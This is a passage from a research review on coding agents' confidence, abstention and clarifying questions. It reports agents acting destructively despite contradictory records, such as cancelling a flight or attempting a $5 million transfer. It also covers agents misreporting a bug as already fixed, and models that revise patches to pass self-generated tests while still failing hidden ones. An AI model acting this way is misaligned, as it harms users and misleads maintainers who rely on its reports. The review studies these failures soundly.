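The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. When Gemini's estimate was near 100%, the patch was right only about one time in five, so a threshold of 0.87 would have let most of those wrong patches through. The estimates' ability to rank the patches is less certain, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% interval for the AUROC of the ordinary review is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, which is no better than chance, but also scores high enough to be of some use.

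Looking for bugs lowered the estimates by about 12 to 15 points. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-seeking reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

For GPT, though, the bug search lowered the estimates almost equally for right patches (11 points) and wrong ones (12 points). Kaddour and colleagues show that recalibrating the ordinary estimates is a better way to make such an overall correction. It reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across answers grouped by confidence, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most recalibrated estimates would probably be near the 35% success rate, so an assistant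 with a threshold of 0.87 would abstain on nearly everything. For Claude and Gemini, the bug search lowered the estimates more for wrong patches than for right ones, which would help a threshold separate them, but the differences could be due to chance. The bug search also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Seeing the finished patch may mislead the reviewer. For all three models, agents' estimates before starting work had slightly higher AUROCs than the ordinary reviews, although the differences were well within the margin of error. On one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a plausible patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

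A drop in confidence during a run was no better at predicting failure. Claude's average confidence estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded.

### Tests of later models

Evidence on later models is mixed, and some of it comes from answering questions rather than writing code. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated and used a wider range of scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap is much smaller than GPT-5.2-Codex's on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks are not comparable, and a model that gives nearly every answer 98% will look better calibrated if it is right more often. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, found that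 newer models were not always better calibrated.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, obtained better results by giving models a record of their past performance. Their tests covered coding and agent tasks, with models including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5. For each new task, the method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often it was right. This can reveal, for example, that a model is right only six times in ten when it states a confidence of 0.9. The model then reads some of these cases and revises its estimate, and the method averages the revised estimate with the past success rate.

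This matched or beat agreement among ten samples on AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons, while generating only one answer. Withholding the least confident tenth of results raised the success rate on agent tasks by up to 8.7 points, which is close to the most that withholding a tenth can achieve. If 80% of runs succeed and every withheld run is a failure, the success rate rises by 8.9 points.

A company could build such a record from its own tests, reviews and repairs, but unnoticed errors would count as successes. The wrong late fee would have counted as a success for six weeks, raising the assistant's confidence in similar guesses.

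### Confidence that code is secure

Code can work as intended and still be insecure. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next to estimate separately how likely their code was to work and how likely it was to be secure. On 100 short Python tasks that tend to produce vulnerabilities, all three models were overconfident on both counts, but less so on security. GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error was 0.40 to 0.43 for security and 0.55 to 0.59 for working code. The exact figures are uncertain because another table in the paper gives about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini on security for the same tasks.

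Part of the gap comes from how the researchers asked the question. They told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but then counted code as secure only if it actually passed them. A model could therefore be right about security and still appear overconfident because the code failed those tests. When Siddiq and colleagues kept only code that passed the functional tests, the calibration error fell by 31 to 39%, to between 0.15 and 0.29. The models were still overconfident, and this filter removed 46 to 86% of the code.

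The estimates were much worse on 125 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in real projects' repositories, where the calibration error rose to about 0.7. Between 70 and 83% of all patches counted as insecure even though the models had stated at least 80% confidence in them. Many counted as insecure because the project would not build with the patch, but the error was still about 0.5 among patches that built successfully. The study measures calibration, not discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the estimates could help a reviewer decide which patches to check first.

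### What a passing test leaves open

Running tests usually reveals more than any of these scores, because tests check what the code does. But they check only the cases somebody thought of. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The patches came from three older tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

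The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently.

A different result isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain, often because it was unclear what the software should do. One wrong patch was meant to fix a mathematics library that rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary when a certain option was off. The patch turned off the check in that case, so the library accepted imaginary coordinates too.

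Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong. CodeStory passed the tests on 62% of the issues. If the 11% rate applied to its passing patches, about 55% of all its patches would be right, compared with 89% of those that passed. That is a large improvement, but still below the threshold of 0.95 that applied after testing in the late fee example.

Stricter tests can also reject correct code. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a project that strengthened the SWE-bench tests and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. During that work, the researchers had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 issues because those tests depended on details of the developers' own fix and could have rejected valid alternatives.

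Tests that a model generates for its own patches are weaker evidence. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 50 of 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed generated tests but failed hidden ones, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. The models then revised their patches using the generated tests. The number of patches that passed those tests rose by 22 for each model, but the number that passed them and failed the hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Most of the net gain therefore came from code that was still wrong.

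## Behavioural experiments: do models guess less when errors cost more?

Instead of setting a threshold, a company could tell the assistant what a mistake would cost. For the late fee, the prompt might state that a wrong change costs 7.65 times as much as no change, and let the assistant decide whether it is sure enough to act. That works only if the assistant abstains more often as the stated cost rises. Researchers test this by changing the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the questions the same. If they also record the model's confidence, they can tell whether it misjudges its chances of being right or fails to act on that judgment, which the earlier test with a 95% confidence instruction could not show.

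### Four payoffs for the same questions

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on four-option multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a test covering 57 subjects (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science problems (GPQA). They told each model the points for a right and a wrong answer, asked it to score as high as possible, and let it refuse for 0 points.

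The threshold is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ points, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Threshold | Average from a random guess | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 0.89 | −5.75 | Refuse unless at least 89% sure |
| +1 | −4 | 0.80 | −2.75 | Refuse unless at least 80% sure |
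| +4 | −1 | 0.20 | +0.25 | Always answer |
| +8 | −1 | 0.11 | +1.25 | Always answer |

Stating the payoffs made little difference. The next table gives the six models' average scores on GPQA, in points per question divided by the value of a right answer. A perfect score is 1, and refusing every question scores 0.

| Prompt | +1/−8 | +1/−4 | +4/−1 | +8/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
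| Payoffs stated | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Three separate steps | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The scores without payoffs imply that the models got about 48% of the questions right. With a penalty of 8, they should have refused most of the questions. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6 to 42% of the GPQA questions.

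The models could do the arithmetic when it was the whole task. When Wu and colleagues offered them a plain gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, the models refused the extreme version 93 to 99% of the time. This suggested splitting the original task into three separate requests: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and decide whether to submit it. With a penalty of 8, separating the requests raised GPT-4o's score on MedQA from 0.16 to 0.48. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement.

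Separate steps helped mainly because the models then calculated expected values more often. In one printed response, the model starts from a confidence of 0.95, calculates an expected score of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, and correctly decides to answer. In another, the model starts from the same confidence but skips the calculation and concludes that the possible loss is too large. Even with separate steps, the models kept refusing some questions when a random guess would have raised their expected score. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, their average score was still worse than if they had refused every question.

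### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* describes RiskEval, a wider test of ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The penalty λ for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from GPQA, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Each model also stated its confidence.

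Abstention and stated confidence hardly changed over this range. The basic prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. But a second version that told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models when to abstain, counting an answer only if its stated confidence met the threshold for that penalty. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer scores close to −1 and abstaining scores 0.

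| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models scored better with the outside rule, but every score in the table is below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 0.91 on questions it got right only about 7% of the time. The gains on this exam therefore show mostly that abstaining helps when a model is usually wrong, and provide little evidence about whether its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

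GPQA is a better test of the rule because the models answered more of its questions correctly and most were better calibrated. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.16 to 0.26, both better than never answering. A company with reasonably calibrated confidence scores should therefore apply the threshold in its own software instead of describing the penalty to the model.

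Penalties have some effect on how often models guess. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models never abstained on 1,273 medical questions under any of five penalty conditions, but some abstained more on GPQA as the penalty rose. GPT-4o was the most sensitive, abstaining on 5% of questions with no penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100. At that penalty, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 0.99. GPT-4o gets about half of these questions right, so it should have abstained far more often.

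These experiments all used exam questions and imaginary points. A coding agent can run the program before it decides, and its mistakes have consequences beyond a score, so it might behave differently.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

The closest coding evidence comes from Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents often made needless edits when the reported bug was already fixed. Their benchmark, FixedBench, varies the instructions rather than the cost of an error, so it tests whether wording can make an agent hold back and how that wording affects its handling of bugs that still need work.

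The researchers tested four prompts on two models. One contained only the bug report. Another told the agent to edit the code, a third told it to reproduce the bug and then fix it, and the last told it to reproduce the bug and make no changes if the bug was gone. For comparison, they applied faulty patches from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to 150 issues, so that the bugs still needed fixing.

| Prompt | Fixed bugs rightly left alone, Sonnet 4.6 | Same, GPT-5.4 mini | Partly fixed bugs wrongly left alone, Sonnet 4.6 | Same, GPT-5.4 mini |
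|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65% | 61% | 71% | 77% |
| Edit the code | 57% | 37% | – | – |
| Reproduce, then fix | 66% | 48% | – | – |
| Reproduce, then fix or leave alone | 81% | 89% | 81% | 94% |

Permission to leave the code alone mattered more than the check itself. With the last two prompts, Sonnet recognized about equally often (80% and 81% of runs) that the bug was already fixed, but it refrained from editing much more often when the prompt allowed it. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.4 mini, whose rate of correct abstention rose from 62% at the lowest reasoning setting to 66% at the highest, a difference that could be chance.

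The permissive prompt also made both models leave partly fixed bugs unedited more often. For every 100 of these bugs, Sonnet's edits fell from 29 to 19 and its successful fixes from 8.7 to 6.0, so only about a quarter of the edits it gave up would have worked. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share was about 15%. These estimates are rough because the numbers of fixes are small, but both shares are far below the 0.87 threshold, so the agents were right to withhold those edits. On ordinary bugs that nobody had touched, the permissive prompt did not reduce either model's success rate.

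The prompt instructed the agent to explain its inaction by reporting that the issue was no longer present, rather than that it could not find a fix. A maintainer who believes a false report may close the ticket and leave the bug in the program. Such an abstention can do as much harm as a wrong patch, and a threshold that values an abstention at an hour of developer time would then be too high.

Evidence in the repository also affected the agents' choices. Sonnet correctly left the code alone in 65% of cases when it had the project's history and a working test environment, but only 50% without them. With the permissive prompt, the drop was smaller, from 81% to 73%, because the agent kept trying to reproduce the bug.

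### Actions that change something

If models took into account how serious an error would be without being told, they should be more careful before sending money or deleting a file than before writing a report. Liu and colleagues partly test this with a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other differs by a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or a record that contradicts the instruction.

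An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second, so one that always acts or always abstains scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini was right on 91% of the tasks where it should act and 65% of those where it should abstain, while Opus was right on 77% and 79%. Most models, like Gemini, did better on the tasks where they should act, with averages of 81% and 59%.

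About half of the pairs called for an action that changes something, and the rest asked only for information. The models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the first group and 61.8% of the second, so the prospect of a lasting change did not make them more careful. This comparison is weaker than one that raises the stakes of a single task, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Some individual failures were extreme. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

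In tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A coding agent could make the same mistake by changing a database before reading how other programs use it.

### What stated confidence predicts

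RiskEval treats stated confidence as the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested that assumption on eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

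Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Scores based on token probabilities showed no clear gap between the two. A measure of correctness alone should predict the decision only to the extent that the decision follows correctness, so stated confidence seems to reflect something more.

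A gap alone doesn't prove that confidence reflects more than an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence would predict those decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without lengthy reasoning, the remainder predicted whether the model withheld its answer (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). Token probabilities were a less reliable comparison for models that reason first, because the final answer carries only part of their uncertainty.

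The internal activity of one model, Gemma 4, fits this account. A simple classifier using the model's state just after it answered predicted whether it would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing that state along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

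This is compatible with RiskEval, where stated confidence had little to do with decisions, because the two experiments measure different things. Kumaran's shows which answers a model withholds when it decides separately whether to give them, while RiskEval's shows that the number withheld barely changes with the penalty. A model can rank its answers consistently and still use the wrong cut-off. For a coding assistant, a stated 90% may partly reflect the model's readiness to deliver the patch. If so, a company that filters patches by stated confidence gets less independent evidence than it thinks. Kumaran's questions did not include code, so the size of the effect in coding is unknown.

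### Why grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the implied confidence threshold for answering is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

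Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets three of them right. At one point per correct answer, the guesser scores 73 and the abstainer 70, even though the guesser made 27 errors. With a penalty of 9 points for each error, the guesser would score −170 and the abstainer would still score 70.

The 2025 paper reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores an empty patch the same as a wrong one and is the source of the coding tasks in FixedBench. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect a related cause in training, because nearly all the practice tasks for coding agents require a change.

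The argument explains why a model would guess by default, but it less clearly explains why models keep guessing after a prompt states a penalty. The result with separate steps suggests another cause: models can weigh a gamble but don't reliably do so while also solving a problem. Both causes could operate together, and training that rewards the right decision might address both.

### Training with a stated target

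As a remedy, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target and its matching penalty in each question's instructions. An explicit target lets one model do well at every setting. Without it, a model that answers freely would do well only on lenient tests, and its developer would have to choose between lenient and strict ones. Researchers could also test the behaviour directly by raising the target and checking whether errors fall. The paper recommends adding such targets to established tests, including SWE-bench, but it proposes a change to grading and does not report a trained model.

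*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried that wording in training. The researchers put a random target between 0 and 1 in the prompt for each training question. The model made fewer false statements as training went on, but its refusal rate did not follow the target. It refused too often even at a target of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. It had become more cautious in general, which doesn't help a company that needs different thresholds for log messages and payment code. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a different training method, RLEC, designed to make the model's decision to answer or refuse follow the target.

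A fixed penalty changes behaviour, sometimes abruptly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on grade-school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The model started at 70% accuracy, so answering and abstaining had the same expected score at a penalty of about 2.3 (0.70/0.30).

With a penalty 25% above the break-even level, the threshold was 0.75. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose past 75% within 40 training steps, and it went on answering 94% of the questions, although theory had seemed to favour abstaining. With a penalty four times the break-even level, the threshold was 0.90. Accuracy reached only 77 to 80% in the two runs, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

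The average model in these runs behaved much as Chow's rule would predict. But it gave up on every problem, as an assistant equally confident in every patch would. A good policy would have kept answering the easiest problems, some of which the model probably had a better than 90% chance of solving. A developer who sets the penalty from a model's accuracy at the start of training may find it too weak a few hours later, while one who starts with a high penalty may get a model that never tries.

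### Training with a calibration reward

Another approach is to train the confidence itself and leave the threshold to whoever uses the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and reward it by

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model had given the wrong answer only 10% confidence, it would have lost just 0.01.

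Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. In general, the best confidence to state is the true probability *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the *c* at the front of the formula, the model could earn the maximum reward by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

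Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed paragraphs the model needed. Those questions resemble the late-fee example, where the assistant may lack the fact that determines the unit. They compared the trained model with one trained the ordinary way, which rewards only right answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other question sets | AUROC on the other sets |
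|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC at chance, as expected from a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised AUROC, which is just as useful because a company can't do that by rescaling the old scores.

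The untrained model was already badly overconfident, so rewarding right answers cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. If a model is overconfident by that much, a patch it gives 90% confidence is right about 69% of the time, well below a threshold of 0.87. On mathematics, the calibration reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained to judge the answers did equally well on calibration and better on AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

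Damani and colleagues did not test their method on code. Its reward depends on whether each answer is right, which for code usually means whether it passes the tests. A model trained this way would learn to predict whether its code passes. If the tests don't catch wrong units, the model could become well calibrated about passing them and still be confident in code that calculates the wrong late fee.

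*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) adds rules for abstaining without changing the coding model. Its method, CodeRefuser, calculates several scores for a set of programming tasks that come with test cases. It then looks for score cut-offs that keep the failure rate among accepted tasks below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) proposes a framework in which abstention can either be built into training or added to an existing model as a calibrated threshold.

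CodeRefuser's guarantee is useful to a company that can collect past tasks similar to its future ones. Like any cap on selective risk, however, it limits only the average failure rate across accepted tasks, and it counts only the failures that tests detect. It also does not account for how much harm a failure does, so the company would have to set a stricter limit for code whose errors would do more harm.

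## Experiments on asking: what a clarifying question gains, and when

A clarifying question interrupts the developer, but if the developer knows the answer, the assistant can replace an uncertain guess with code that is probably right.

### What the cents-or-dollars question is worth

The value of a question is the expected cost it avoids minus the cost of asking it. Without asking, the assistant would choose the cheaper of guessing and abstaining, so a question that settles the matter is worth

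value = min((1 − *p*) × *E*, *A*) − *Q*

where *Q* is the cost of asking. Suppose the payment code doesn't reveal the unit of the `amount` column and the assistant is 70% sure of dollars. Asking takes six minutes of a developer's time, or 0.1 units. Assume for now that the developer's answer is always right and the assistant then writes correct code.

| | Production error costs 6 (*E* = 2.95) | Production error costs 100 (*E* = 7.65) |
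|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of guessing dollars | 0.89 | 2.30 |
| Cost of abstaining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cost of asking | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value of the question | 0.79 | 0.90 |

People with different estimates of repair costs would disagree about whether the assistant should guess or abstain here, but they should all want it to ask. The higher estimate adds 1.41 units to the cost of guessing but only about 0.1 to the value of the question, because the assistant could always abstain at a cost of 1 unit.

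When a reliable answer is available, the alternative to guessing is asking rather than abstaining. The threshold for guessing then becomes 1 − *Q*/*E*, which is 0.97 on the low estimate and 0.99 on the high one.

Asking a developer who doesn't know the answer wastes six minutes of their time. A confident but mistaken answer does more harm, because the assistant then writes the wrong code. With *E* = 7.65, asking is no better than abstaining once about 12% of answers are wrong (0.1 + 0.12 × 7.65 = 1.02). Asking is also useless if the repository already contains the answer, or if every answer would lead to the same code, as with a percentage fee.

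### How the value falls during a run

An answer that comes late is worth less if the agent has already built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*V*(*t*) is the value of the missing fact at point *t* in the run, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that fact. If half of the actions depend on it, the fact is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start, assuming the agent cannot undo those actions.

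To measure the decline, the researchers took 84 tasks with some information removed and supplied it partway through the run, in a message that began with words such as "By the way". The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the model needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

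The missing information concerned the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context. Each model tried each task three times under each condition, and the table shows the share of cases in which at least one try succeeded. SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs, and MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use outside software tools.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
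|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

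On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal added 38 percentage points at 10% of the run and almost nothing by 70%. In code repair, goal, input and constraint information still helped at 90% of the run, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. Late information about the goal kept about 60% of its early benefit in code repair, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written.

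Each row of the code-repair figures rests on only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the dip to 0.67 and the recovery to 0.81 are probably noise. Some tasks took only one action, so their five points are all the same. The unit of the `amount` column is closest to context, but the code repairs included only 12 such combinations, too few to show a pattern. On a third benchmark, which covered office work, success rates were too low for timing to make a clear difference.

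Gulati and colleagues also counted the actions that came before the message and were absent from runs with full instructions. In code repair, this wasted work rose from 0.7 actions when the message came at the 10% point to 10.4 at the 90% point. It grew about fifteenfold, while the part of the run before the message grew ninefold. The count overstates the waste, since exploring a repository can be useful even under a wrong assumption.

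This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how the consequences of a wrong assumption grow as an agent works. But it covers only one run, so it leaves out what happens later, such as colleagues writing a waiver or a report that relies on the mistake. It also counts the agent's actions rather than people's time or customers' money.

### Questions before coding or during it

A second experiment let agents choose their own questions. For *SWE-Clar* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a language model that plays the client and has the full requirements. The agent passes a task only if its finished software passes every acceptance test.

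Asking the client questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 6% of tasks with no client contact to 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 5% to 39%. With the full requirements from the start, the models passed 75% and 71%. Even after asking, both were far below a threshold of 87%, so a company would still need to test and review their work.

In those runs, the agent had to ask all its questions before it began to code. The researchers also tried letting it switch back and forth between asking and coding.

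| Model | Passed, questions before coding | Passed, questions also during coding | Passed only with questions before | Passed only with questions during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 26 | 30 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 13 | 29 | 3 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. The more flexible agents also scored lower on a separate quiz about the requirements, by 13 points for Luna and 22 for Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers. An agent that can ask later may also start coding with too few questions answered, which a separate question phase would prevent. The result favours asking first for these two models. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the strongest model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, which passed 67% of the tasks when it asked questions before coding.

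Agents also tended to stop asking too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully disclosed only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end of a typical conversation.

### Choosing which questions to ask

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a clarifying question is useful by checking whether its answer would change the code. A model first lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. The method drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it generates three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree on their group's result, so that a bug in one program isn't mistaken for a real difference.

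With a flat $25 late fee, an invoice with an `amount` of 24000 becomes 24025 if the column holds dollars and 26500 if it holds cents, so the method keeps the question. With a 2% fee, both readings return 24480, so the method drops it. A question about the wording of a log message could also pass this test. The test shows only whether a question could matter, and the company still needs the error cost to judge how much.

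Fang and colleagues tested the method on 499 short programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification. Across four models, it asked an average of 38% of the questions that the benchmark lists as necessary, compared with 19% when the models decided for themselves whether to ask. A slightly larger share of its questions were necessary, at 45% compared with 42%. Without the step that checks whether the request already contains the answer, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that were necessary fell from 36% to 26%.

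Better questions only slightly increased the share of programs that passed their tests. With GPT-5.5, the share rose from 62.5% when the model decided for itself to 64.6%, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. This may be because the models often guess the usual interpretation correctly, so asking would prevent few errors.

An agent can ask only about assumptions it has noticed. Fang and colleagues also built an add-on for Claude Code that reviews each finished change for decisions the request left open. In 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions it listed were missing from the agent's own report. Such a list lets a developer check several assumptions at once before merging, but the agent has already written the code by then.

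Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. They rewarded questions that the bug report didn't already answer, that were specific to the bug, that a user could answer, and that asked for the kinds of information most closely linked to successful repairs. Of these kinds, error messages ranked highest. They removed details from 250 bug reports and let each model ask one set of questions before the agent started work.

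| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full bug report | 41.6% | 0 |

The numbers of bugs CLARITI and GPT-5 fixed differed by only three, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. They attribute this to the clutter that unanswerable questions add to the agent's instructions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else probably contributed.

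Suppose each extra fix saves a developer an hour and failed attempts do no harm. On these results, GPT-5's questions would save an average of about 1.6 minutes each and CLARITI's about 2.9 minutes, before counting the time spent answering. A developer who takes longer than that to answer a typical question would lose time overall. The question about the `amount` column can be worth six minutes because its answer determines whether the fee is right, but most questions in this test had no such effect.

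### How often agents ask in practice

Deployed agents rarely seem to ask clarifying questions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

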